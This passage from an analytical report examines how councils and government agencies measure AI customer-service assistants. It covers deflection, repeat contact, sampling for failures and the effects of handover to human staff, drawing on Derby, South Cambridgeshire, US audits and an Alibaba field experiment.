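Derby's most striking number dates from Darcie's upgrade on 20 May 2025, and there are three versions of it.

| Source | What fell | By how much | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derby City Council | Calls to the switchboard | 84% | Peak times since the upgrade |
| Hickman, a trade journalist | Transferred calls | 84% | Peak times on the first day |
| CCIN, a network of councils | Misdirected calls | 85% | Not stated |

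The council's announcement refers to a course starting in June as still to come, so "since the upgrade" covers at most 11 days. Hickman's *Derby City Council launches UK’s first generative AI phone assistant* gives the figure for a single day.

The 84% fall can't describe all the calls that Darcie passed to staff. If 43% of queries still went to an adviser, transfers could have fallen by at most 57% for the same number of calls, and only if every query had gone to staff before the upgrade. A fall of 84% would have required far fewer people to ring.

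The figures fit together if "switchboard" means a central team of operators rather than the whole council. Computer Weekly's *Derby City Council extends AI project with multi-million deal* says the assistants can send a call to any of 40 departments. A better assistant would send more callers straight to the right department, so fewer would reach the switchboard by default. This would also explain the third version, in CCIN's *ICS.AI working with Derby City Council* (2026), which lists the supplier's marketing chief as its contact.

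The figure most likely means that Darcie sent 84% fewer calls to the general switchboard at busy times on the first day of the upgrade. That would be a real improvement in routing, but the figure covers only one day and doesn't measure how many residents got an answer or how many still needed staff.

### What Derby says it saved

Derby attributes savings of £200,000 a year to the original assistants. According to Derby News, the savings came from reducing the use of agency workers by the equivalent of four full-time staff and spending £100,000 less on contractors.

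This saving is small for so many deflected queries. The assistants took about half a million questions in six months and deflected 43% of them, a rate of roughly 430,000 a year, so the saving is about 47p per deflected query. If each one had saved staff a £5 call, as in the invented example earlier, the total would have been over £2 million. However, callers may ask several questions in one call, and some of the calls may never have taken much staff time. The council also says it reinvested some of the savings in complex calls, which wouldn't show up as a budget cut.

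A figure of £12.25 million often appears next to the deflection rate. It covers the council's whole AI programme, and most of it has nothing to do with answering residents' questions.

| Area | Expected annual saving |
|---|---|
| Adult social care | £8.9 million |
| Customer services | £1 million |
| Children's services | £0.95 million |
| Debt management | £0.9 million |
| Other council staff | £0.5 million |

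In *Transforming the Council using AI Technology*, a report to the council's cabinet, Haynes (2023) expected the customer services saving to come from deflecting simple and complex requests and from managing emails. The council budgeted for only £275,000 of that saving in 2024/25. Haynes put the cost of the whole programme at about £7.4 million up to 2027/28.

The £12.25 million was a forecast in December 2023. In May 2026 the council said its AI programme "has now identified £12.25 million", the same amount to the nearest £10,000. CCIN also uses the word "identified", but Rayo describes the money as saved in its headline. Neither the council nor CCIN states how much of the total has reached the budget.

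None of these figures accounts for the cost of wrong answers. In the earlier invented example, that cost made a 90% deflection target more expensive than having no assistant.

### The councils' case for deflection

A council has to compare its assistant with the service residents would otherwise get, which may be a long queue. Before Derby introduced Darcie, callers heard a recorded list of numbered options. More than 60% of residents' contact came by phone, and most callers asked similar questions or called about a few services. If Darcie answers 20 people who want to know their bin day, a tenant with a complicated problem has 20 fewer people ahead of her.

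Paul Simpson, the council's chief executive, told Computer Weekly that the assistants had freed staff time for residents with more complex needs, and that cutting services year after year was not sustainable. Brammall's slides more frankly describe the priority as saving money while minimising the effect on services. They also mention the need to avoid a section 114 notice, a formal warning that a council can't balance its budget. A council in that position may have to cut staff whether or not it uses an assistant.

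The claim about staff time is plausible. CCIN reports that Derby's waiting times halved, but gives neither the times nor the periods it compared. A council could test the claim better by comparing, before and after the launch, how long residents with complex queries waited and how many of those queries staff settled in one call.

Answers outside office hours are a clearer benefit, although demand for them depends on the channel. In Derby's first six months, about a third of people using the website assistants did so out of hours, compared with 2.4% of phone callers. Derby News suggests that people ring when they expect to reach a person. If out-of-hours users asked about as many questions each as other users, these shares imply about 20,000 out-of-hours questions. Computer Weekly reports only "more than 4,000", so the two sources probably count different things.

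Out-of-hours use can also raise the deflection rate without helping anyone. An assistant can't hand over a call at 10pm, so every call at that hour counts as deflected, even if the resident needed staff. The slides list opening hours as an area for further savings, but if Derby closed its phone lines an hour earlier, the deflection rate would rise while residents got less help. Reporting the rate separately for staffed and unstaffed hours would prevent this distortion.

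### South Cambridgeshire

South Cambridgeshire publishes an accuracy rate for its assistant, Sam, but no deflection rate. The Local Government Association's *South Cambridgeshire* reports that 86% to 90% of users who rated Sam gave it a thumbs-up. The council also noticed fewer calls in the chatbot's first three months than a year earlier. The size of the fall isn't public, and a comparison between two years can't separate the chatbot's effect from other causes, such as a change to bin rounds.

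The council also estimates that routine requests for information make up 27% of its incoming calls. At that share, a target of 50% would require the assistant to handle many calls that are not routine, so it would be useful for every council to make this estimate before setting a target. A larger share of Derby's calls may be routine than of South Cambridgeshire's, but without a similar estimate nobody can tell whether Darcie's 54% is ambitious or too high.

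South Cambridgeshire expects its average call to get longer as simple queries move to the chatbot, and it is monitoring this. Longer calls could mean that staff are spending more time on complex cases, or that residents are confused by a wrong answer from the chatbot. The council would need to listen to some of the calls to find out which.

A contained conversation can easily be a failure. Sam appears on the council's "Contact us" page, yet users frequently ask it how to contact the council. The council concludes that they have trouble finding the information on the page, but some of them may want to speak to a person. If Sam replies with the phone number, the conversation ends without involving staff and counts as contained, even though the user's next step is to phone the council.

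None of the British councils discussed so far publishes a repeat contact rate alongside its deflection or containment rate. Audits of government services in the United States examine in more detail what such figures leave out.

### Audits in the United States

The US Social Security Administration, which pays pensions and disability benefits, now has a chatbot on its phone line that answers 74 frequent questions. Its Office of the Inspector General found in *Social Security Administration’s Telephone Metrics* (2025) that automation handled about 2.9 million calls a month in the 2025 fiscal year, up from 300,000 the year before. The agency counted 68 million callers as served that year, a rise of 65%.

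Of about 94 million calls in the audit, automation handled 35 million, staff handled 33 million, and 3 million got a busy message. The audit counts the other 23 million as abandoned, including callbacks that failed or that the agency cancelled at the end of the day. These totals could give three very different deflection rates, depending on how deflection is defined.

| Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|
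| Handled by automation, out of all calls | 37% |
| Handled by automation, out of calls served | 51% |
| Did not reach staff, out of all calls | 65% |

The lowest and highest rates differ only in how they count people who got no service. A council that publishes a deflection rate should therefore also publish the four totals behind it.

The agency's evidence on resolution doesn't cover automation. In its survey after calls, 87% of respondents said the agency had resolved their issue on first contact, but only callers who had spoken to an employee could take the survey. The agency collects feedback about automated services through its website, where it is combined with feedback about all its other channels. The agency also says it routinely reviews transcripts of automated calls, but the audit includes no accuracy rate from those reviews.

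Until April 2025 the agency also wrongly counted each automated response as a separate call, so someone who asked about a replacement card and then about an office address counted twice. Once it corrected this, it could count people who hung up in the automated system without giving a response or completing a task. There were 3.8 million of them between May and September. Part of the reported rise in callers served may come from the earlier double counting.

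The shorter waits in the second half of the year also can't be credited to the chatbot alone. The average time to answer fell from 13.3 minutes in June to 7.5 in July, when about 1,000 staff from local offices began answering the national line each day. The average also understates waits, because anyone who accepts the first offer of a callback counts as waiting zero minutes. In September it was 7 minutes, although people who stayed on hold waited 19 minutes and people who chose a callback waited just over an hour. Nextgov's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report* (2025) reports that critics called the agency's published measures misleading, while the inspector general found them accurate. Both can be right, because the agency calculated the average correctly but used a definition that most callers wouldn't guess.

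KFF Health News reports that John McGing, a former Social Security employee, rang on his son's behalf to ask how to prevent overpayments that the government might later reclaim. The bot gave stock answers to other questions and ignored his key presses, until it apparently malfunctioned and put him through to an agent. If he had hung up after one of those answers, the agency might have counted him as served.

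In *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications* (2026), TIGTA, the inspector general for the American tax authority, examined the authority's chatbot and staffed live chat for people who owe tax. The chatbot gives pre-programmed replies, and people reach the live chat at the end of a chatbot session. The authority made the live chat permanent in June 2025 without having assessed whether either service worked. In an internal document, it had credited chatbots with reducing phone calls, but the auditors found no analysis to support this.

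The chatbot asked users whether its information had helped, and told them that the tax authority was collecting their feedback to improve the service. When the auditors requested the results, officials said they neither collected nor reviewed them. The auditors then tested the chatbot. Of 206 paths through its menus, 29 led to a reply that needed improvement, such as one with a broken link. Of 53 search terms, the chatbot failed to recognise 44 or gave an insufficient reply. It did not recognise "Debit Card", and for some terms it displayed computer code. Any council could run a similar test at little cost.

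Live chat staff at the tax authority closed each conversation with a code, and they used the same code whether they had met the person's need ("resolved") or referred them to another part of the authority ("deflected"). Counted this way, 46% of chats in 2023 and 2024 were resolved. Excluding people who gave up before reaching staff, as the tax authority does, would raise the rate to 58%. The number of people who gave up tripled from about 34,000 in 2023 (counted from February) to 103,000 in 2024. A service that ignores these people can't tell whether its handovers work, because they asked for a person and never got one.

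All these totals are rough. The records contained 22,628 more codes than chats, and one report listed one member of staff as handling 603 chats at once.

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by Congress's auditor, found that the US tax authority's voice and text bots had nearly 25 million sessions in the 2025 filing season, up from over 5 million a year earlier. GAO also reviewed the authority's list of 126 uses of AI, most of them unrelated to answering taxpayers, and found that over a quarter of the entries did not state how the agency would benefit. Session counts show how often people used a bot, but they may rise because people try again after the bot fails them.

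### England's measure of avoidable contact

England once had an official measure, National Indicator 14 (NI 14), that treated "avoidable contact" as a sign of failure. *NI 014*, the Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government's data page, defines this as contact "of low or no value to the customer". The indicator compared all contacts with the number of requests the council had resolved.

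The idea came from John Seddon, a management consultant, who called it "failure demand", meaning demand that arises because an organisation failed to do something or did it wrong. According to Seddon (2009), the Cabinet Office worked on the idea for two years and renamed it "avoidable contact". He did not welcome the new name or the policy. He thought the Cabinet Office did not understand the idea, and that following government guidance directly caused much of the failure demand in public services. The ministry's last data file for the indicator dates from 2010.

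The council tax caller in the earlier example contacted the council twice, on Monday and Thursday, to get one request resolved. NI 14 counts one of those contacts as avoidable, whereas a deflection rate counts her Monday call as a success.

The two measures can move in opposite directions. Suppose a council gets 1,000 contacts in a normal week and its assistant deflects 500 of them. The next week a crew misses several streets, and 200 more residents contact the council about their bins. The assistant deflects 180 of these extra contacts. Its deflection rate rises from 50% to 57% because the bin service got worse.

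The *Customer Service Strategy* of Comhairle nan Eilean Siar, the council for Scotland's Western Isles, says the council should remove the causes of avoidable contacts instead of moving those contacts to a cheaper channel. An assistant's logs can help, because they show what people ask about. Simpson says that Derby has used such information to adjust its services.

As a simple ratio, NI 14 counted a second contact as waste even when a request properly needed two, for instance when a resident had to send a document. It also captured little about residents who gave up after one call, because their requests were never resolved. A council that revived the measure would need to combine it with others.

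### Repeat contact, other channels and abandonment

Repeat contact is the closest modern equivalent to NI 14. To measure it, a council takes the conversations that ended without staff involvement and counts how many of those residents made contact again within, say, seven days.

A deflection rate counts contacts, not people. Suppose 100 residents ring, and staff take 50 of the calls while the assistant keeps the other 50. The assistant answers 30 of its callers properly, and the other 20 ring again. Staff take 10 of these repeat calls, and the assistant keeps the other 10, whose callers then give up. The assistant has kept 60 of 120 calls, a deflection rate of 50%, but it has properly answered only 30 of the 100 residents.

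| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Deflection, by contact | 60 of 120 | 50% |
| Deflection, by resident | 40 of 100 | 40% |
| Resolved by the assistant | 30 of 100 | 30% |
| Repeat contact after the assistant kept the first call | 20 of 50 | 40% |

Some callers in Derby's early figures may have been trying again. Derby News calculated that over six months people asked Ali 17 questions by phone for each Derby Homes property, compared with about two questions to Darcie for each household in the city. On the website, the two assistants had almost the same rate. Other explanations are that tenants may have more to ask and each call may include several questions. Ali also takes homelessness calls from the whole city. A repeat contact rate would have shown how many callers were trying again.

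People also contact the council again after speaking to staff, so the assistant's repeat-contact rate needs to be compared with the rate for staff. If 12% of residents get in touch again after the assistant handles a bin query itself, and 7% do so after staff handle one, the assistant may account for about 5 percentage points. The comparison has to be within a topic, because assistants tend to keep easier queries. Counting repeat contacts over seven days works for a missed bin, but not for a council tax error that shows up only on the next bill.

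The count of repeat contacts must include other channels, or a resident who gives up on the phone and sends an email will look like a success. This matters most for a service that counts diversion to the website as deflection, as Derby did. If the assistant texts 1,000 people a link to a form, the council can find out how many opened it, how many finished the form and how many contacted the council again. Matching phone numbers, email addresses and postcodes will miss some people, so the true rate of repeat contact is probably higher than the measured one. The council should also tell residents about the matching, because it uses their personal data.

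Councils need to count abandoned calls separately for each stage of the call. A caller who hangs up before hearing an answer has got no help, and one who hangs up while waiting for staff has missed the handover. A caller who hangs up just after an answer may be satisfied or annoyed, and the log doesn't show which. Only calls in this last group could count as resolved, and the council has to check a sample of them before reporting them as resolved.

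### Reviewing a random sample

Repeat contact misses everyone who believes a wrong answer or gives up for good. A council can look for them each month in five steps:

1. List every conversation in the month that ended without staff, including abandoned ones.
2. Draw 400 at random.
3. Mix in some conversations that the assistant handed over, cut off just before the transfer.
4. Have people who know the service mark whether each resident got a correct and complete answer or should have reached staff.
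5. Calculate the failure rate from the original 400 only.

The extra conversations in step 3 keep the review blind, because reviewers can't tell which ones the assistant kept. Reviewers also shouldn't see the assistant's confidence or the resident's rating.

Suppose they find 40 failures in the 400. The estimated failure rate p is 10%, and the usual 95% range is

p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n),

where n is the number of conversations reviewed. This gives 10% plus or minus 2.9 points, or about 7% to 13%. If the assistant kept 10,000 conversations that month, it failed between about 700 and 1,300 residents. If it received 20,000 conversations in all, its containment rate was 50%, but it dealt properly with only about 45%.

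Reading 400 conversations takes 20 hours at three minutes each. Staff would have to read four times as many to halve the margin of error. With samples of this size, a fall from 10% one month to 8% the next could be due to chance, because the difference has a margin of error of about 4 points. The council could combine three months of samples before deciding whether an update helped.

Reviewers can miss a failure when they read a transcript, for instance if a link was broken or the resident left out something important. Checking the sample for repeat contact helps catch these cases. If reviewers pass 360 conversations and 18 of those residents get in touch again within a week, staff should check why those 18 came back.

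### Rare and serious failures

A random sample of all conversations is a poor way to find the worst failures. Suppose 50 of the 10,000 conversations came from people who were about to lose their home or were in danger, and the assistant failed 10 of them. A sample of 400 would contain about two of the 50 conversations, and would have roughly a two in three chance of containing none of the 10 failures.

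The overall rate would hardly change even if the sample included such a case. A council could truthfully report that its assistant dealt properly with 90% of the conversations it did not hand over, even if the assistant had failed a fifth of the residents most at risk.

Sampling by topic solves this. Staff would read all 50 high-risk conversations and draw the 400 from the other 9,950. If they found 10 failures in the first group and again found 40 in the 400, they would estimate 10 + 995, or about 1,005, failures for the whole month. They should publish the two groups' rates separately, at 20% and 10%, because the combined rate is still close to 10% and would hide the higher rate in high-risk conversations.

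Finding the 50 is the hard part. The assistant's own topic labels aren't enough, because if it gives someone calling about child abuse the number for council housing, it may well label the call as housing too. Staff can also search all the transcripts for words such as "evicted", "scared" or "no food", whatever the label. Some residents will use none of these words, so staff still need the ordinary random sample to check for calls the search missed.

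In a larger city, there may be too many high-risk conversations for staff to read them all. If they read 50 out of 500 at random and find no failures, the true rate could still be about 6%, or 30 residents, because the upper limit for a sample with no failures is roughly 3 divided by the number reviewed. To bring that limit down to 1%, they would have to read 300 of the 500. For conversations about homelessness or danger at home, it would be better to read every one.

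## A field experiment on what happens after handover

A handover helps a resident only if the member of staff who takes over can solve the problem. The best evidence on whether they can comes from a randomised experiment that Alibaba's shopping site Taobao ran with its customer service workers in August 2024. Wang, Zhu and colleagues analyse it in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*.

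### How the experiment worked

Alibaba randomly assigned 302 workers to use an AI assistant and 345 to work without one. For 17 days, the assistant started the first group's standardised chats, which included many questions about payments. Workers in both groups handled all other chats themselves. The 680,676 chats in the data appear to include the two weeks before the launch, which served as a baseline. Only 5.8% of the chats were standardised enough for the assistant.

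Each of the assistant's chats had a named worker, who could watch it on screen and take over at any time. Workers had about three chats open at once and couldn't watch them all closely, so monitoring software could also trigger a handover. This produced three kinds:

- Technical: the software detected that the query had gone beyond what the assistant could do.
- Emotional: the software detected frustration, or doubts about who or what was replying.
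- Worker-initiated: the worker stepped in before the software did.

Workers took over 7,541 of the 11,507 chats that the assistant started. Its containment rate was therefore 34%, even though it received only standardised queries.

### Faster chats, lower ratings

The next table compares workers who had the assistant with those who did not. Differences marked "n.s." are not statistically significant at the usual 5% level, so chance could explain them.

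| | Chats the assistant could take | Other chats | All chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | −15% | −2% | −3% |
| Customer rating, out of 5 | −0.41 | +0.09 | +0.06 (n.s.) |
| Repeat contact within seven days | +2.3 points (n.s.) | +0.2 points (n.s.) | +0.3 points (n.s.) |

(Wang and colleagues estimate durations on a logarithmic scale and read the results directly as percentages. That makes little difference here, but it turns one fall of 48% into 65%. The percentages in these tables are converted.)

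Wang and colleagues conclude that the assistant had little effect on repeat contact, which followed 43% of all chats. For the chats the assistant could take, the margin of error runs from a fall of about half a percentage point to a rise of about five, so this conclusion is less certain than it sounds. When they repeated the analysis by hour instead of by day, they found a statistically significant rise of 2.5 points. The assistant may well have left a few more queries unsettled than staff would have.

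### Results by kind of handover

The researchers studied the three kinds of handover by pairing each of the assistant's chats with a similar one that a worker without the assistant had handled from the start.

| | Share of the assistant's chats | Duration | Repeat contact | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical handover | 44% | +21% | +0.4 points (n.s.) | −0.01 (n.s.) |
| Emotional handover | 9% | +50% | +6.0 points | −0.93 |
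| Worker-initiated handover | 12% | +10% | −3.2 points (n.s.) | −0.52 |
| No handover | 35% | −48% | −0.6 points (n.s.) | −0.86 |

After a technical handover, customers ended up about as well off as if they had gone straight to staff, but the process took longer. After an emotional handover, they did worse on every measure. When workers stepped in on their own initiative, ratings fell a little over half as much, and there is weak evidence that fewer customers had to come back.

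When each effect is weighted by its number of chats, about two-thirds of the fall in ratings comes from chats that never reached staff (the bottom row of the table), and less than a fifth from emotional handovers. Because repeat contact was no higher than with staff, Wang and colleagues think customers disliked the assistant's style. That is plausible, but nobody checked whether some of these chats were missed handovers. The monitoring software had also removed the chats that showed signs of trouble, so the rest were probably easier than the chats they were paired with. If so, the assistant should have had less repeat contact than staff, but it had about the same.

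### Late handovers and workers' effort

Emotional handovers came much later in the chat than the other two kinds, after the customer's mood had worsened. By a rough estimate from the published averages, customers exchanged about seven rounds of messages with the assistant before an emotional handover, compared with about three before a technical one and three or four before a worker stepped in.

Workers also did less after emotional handovers. They sent 8.9 messages on average, compared with 10.0 after technical handovers and 9.9 after handovers they had initiated. A language model graded the content of their messages, and two people checked a sample of its grades. The model rated workers as proactive, such as by explaining or following up unprompted, in 44% of emotional handovers and in 57% to 58% of the others. After emotional handovers, workers asked fewer useful questions and offered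 vaguer solutions, but showed about as much empathy as after the others.

Workers in these chats sent 11% fewer messages and took part in 6% fewer rounds than after technical handovers. Wang and colleagues describe this as much less effort, which is stronger than the figures justify. They also point out that workers accounted for only 43% of the rounds, compared with 65% after technical handovers, but that gap mostly reflects how long the assistant had carried on before the worker arrived.

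The researchers' explanation is that workers try less hard when a chat looks beyond saving. Pay may also have contributed. Alibaba multiplied workers' pay by a quality bonus for chats the assistant couldn't take, but apparently paid a flat rate for the ones it could. A worker would therefore have earned nothing extra for taking the time to win back a frustrated customer. The flat rate applied to all three kinds of handover, so it can't alone explain the difference between them, but it would have discouraged effort most where a chat needed the most time. A council that judges its staff by the number of calls they finish creates a similar incentive.

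A study of debt collection avoids one weakness of this evidence, because the switch to a human came on a fixed day, regardless of how the conversation was going. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, found that AI callers were much worse than people at getting borrowers to repay. Replacing the AI with human callers six days after a missed payment closed much of the gap. But a year later, borrowers whom the AI had called first had repaid 1% less of the original late payment, and they were more likely to miss later ones. The result shows that a human takeover doesn't always undo the effects of earlier contact with an AI, although persuading people to pay is very different from answering their questions.

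Giving staff AI help after a chatbot has failed may not solve the problem either. *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, discusses Zhang and Narayandas's experiment on AI assistance in online chats. According to Wang and colleagues' summary of the experiment, the assistance improved speed and customers' mood in some chats but worked poorly when the service had already failed the customer.

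### The benefit to other chats

Workers with the assistant also did slightly better on the chats it was not involved in, which made up about 94% of the total. Their ratings on these chats rose by 0.09 points out of 5. They had as many chats open at once as other workers, but while handling one of these harder chats they switched away less often and spent about six seconds less on other chats (the time away averaged 213 seconds).

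This gives some support to the councils' claim that an assistant frees staff to concentrate on complex queries. The quality bonus may have strengthened the effect, since it rewarded attention to these chats. A council that reduces its staff as calls fall may not see the same benefit, because the remaining staff may have no more time for each resident than before.

Wang and colleagues discuss giving supervision to a separate team. Specialists might notice frustration sooner, but they would spend all day with customers the assistant had already annoyed, and the benefit to other chats might disappear. The experiment did not test this.

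### How far to trust the comparison

Alibaba assigned workers at random, so the overall effects on duration and ratings are credible. It did not randomize the kind of handover, so differences between the kinds may partly arise because some involve harder cases.

The pairing reduces this problem because it took into account the topic, the worker's past performance, and the tone and urgency of the customer's first message, among other things. Customers in the emotional group started out slightly calmer than those in the technical group. Their first messages averaged 1.73 on a scale from 1 (neutral) to 5 (severely negative), compared with 1.84 in the technical group.

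But chats with similar first messages can develop differently. Suppose the customers in two paired chats politely ask for a refund, and the rules allow it for one but not the other. The customer who is refused may become frustrated, whoever refuses her. Her frustration would then be attributed to the assistant or the late handover, even though the refusal caused it. The figures for emotional handovers therefore probably overstate the harm. Workers may also have stepped into chats they thought they could save, which would make early intervention look better than it is.

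The result for technical handovers is more reliable. These chats were probably harder than the ones they were paired with, because the software had detected a problem, yet their quality after handover matched that of chats handled by a person from the start.

The ratings deserve more caution than the repeat contact figures. Customers rated 17% of all chats, but 23% of those in the emotional group and its paired chats. If frustrated customers were more likely to leave a rating, the fall of 0.93 would overstate the whole group's dissatisfaction.

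A better test of timing would randomise when handover happens. A council could send half its callers to staff after one failed attempt and the other half after three, leaving out any call that a safety rule sends to staff immediately. Each group would need about 610 callers with at least one failed attempt for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in repeat contact from 20% to 14%.

### What could carry over to a council

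There appears to be no published trial that randomised handovers in a public contact centre, and no before-and-after study that followed what happened to people once staff took over. South Cambridgeshire compared its call volumes with the previous year's, but that comparison does not cover handovers or their results.

The public-sector trial closest to this subject took place in Los Angeles. *Helping the Helpers* reports that a chatbot made benefits caseworkers 40% more accurate on average, with the largest gains on the hardest cases. But the caseworkers used the chatbot themselves, so it didn't hand members of the public over to staff. Two Norwegian studies are closer to the subject, but neither measured outcomes in a trial. Schibbye (2021), in *Improving handovers between a public service chatbot and chat employees*, examined how the welfare agency's chatbot passed people to chat staff.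 Vassilakopoulou, Haug and colleagues (2023), in *Developing human/AI interactions for chat-based customer services*, worked with a public body on how staff and chatbots could operate as a team.

Councils therefore have to rely on evidence from Alibaba, and some of its findings are likely to apply to them better than others. Late handover probably does harm at councils too, because the harm depends more on people's patience than on the technology. Residents may even be less patient about a tenancy than shoppers are about a parcel. Staff are also likely to be able to rescue a routine query after a technical failure, as they did at Alibaba, provided the resident reaches them quickly.

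That condition is demanding, because a Taobao customer already had a worker assigned to the chat, whereas a resident usually joins a queue. Alibaba's handovers also took place in text, so the worker could skim the earlier conversation. Staff answering a phone line may know nothing about the call when it arrives.

The percentages themselves won't carry over to council chatbots. The assistant dates from 2024, and a newer one might fail less often but leave staff with harder queries. Its supervisors were remote gig workers, paid by the chat. Its customers may also have been annoyed before they started using it. In early 2024, according to *Generative AI in Action* (2026), Taobao's customers talked to a simpler chatbot before they could reach staff. If they still did in August, the assistant was the second chatbot they had to deal with.

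Shoppers can also switch to another retailer, but a resident can't choose which council bills her for council tax, so she can only keep ringing or give up.

The experiment offers little reassurance about housing and safety queries. Alibaba's software looked for signs of frustration, so it could miss a tenant facing eviction who stays polite and calm. The experiment also did not test whether staff could make up for a delay when someone is in danger.

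### What to measure after a handover

The first step is to count actual transfers, not just offers of one. In a live test of two versions of an assistant, *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) found that the share of replies offering a human fell from 9.56% to 2.49%, while the rate of actual handovers barely changed, from 8.56% to 8.20%. A council that counted only offers would have thought that handovers had fallen sharply. The steady rate doesn't prove that the right people reached a human, which has to be measured with precision and recall.

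**Waiting time** should start when the resident first needed staff. If the council tax caller says she can't pay, spends four more minutes with the assistant and then holds for eight, she has waited twelve minutes, but a standard queue report shows only eight. Alongside the average, the council should publish a measure of the longest waits, such as the time within which staff reached 90% of callers.

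**Repetition** depends on what the assistant passes on. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends sending the original request word for word, what the assistant tried, why it handed over, the current state of the task, and a suggested next step. Some commercial products already send a transcript or summary, but *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) points out about three of them that this doesn't show the recipient has understood it. A council could listen to 100 handed-over calls and count those in which staff asked for something the resident had already explained, not counting identity checks or quick confirmations such as "You can't pay this month, is that right?"

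**Routing** is the share of handovers in which the first team could deal with the query. Transfer logs will miss some failures, because staff may give the resident another number instead of transferring her. The resident may also have misunderstood what she was doing. Code for America's *Designing Chatbots That Improve the Experience of Accessing Benefits* reports that nearly half the users of a virtual assistant for a nutrition programme in New York State believed they were starting an application. Staff who receive a handover should therefore check what the resident is trying to do before following the assistant's label.

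To measure **resolution**, the council should compare repeat contact among residents who were handed over with repeat contact among similar residents who went straight to staff, since the failed attempt with the assistant may account for any difference. It should calculate this separately for each trigger, because an overall average can hide a large effect. At Alibaba, repeat contact rose by only about half a point on average across all three kinds of handover, but by six points after emotional handovers.

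Repeat contact is too slow a measure for handovers about homelessness or safety. Staff should follow up every one of these and record whether the right team acted in time, for example whether a housing officer spoke to a tenant before their eviction.
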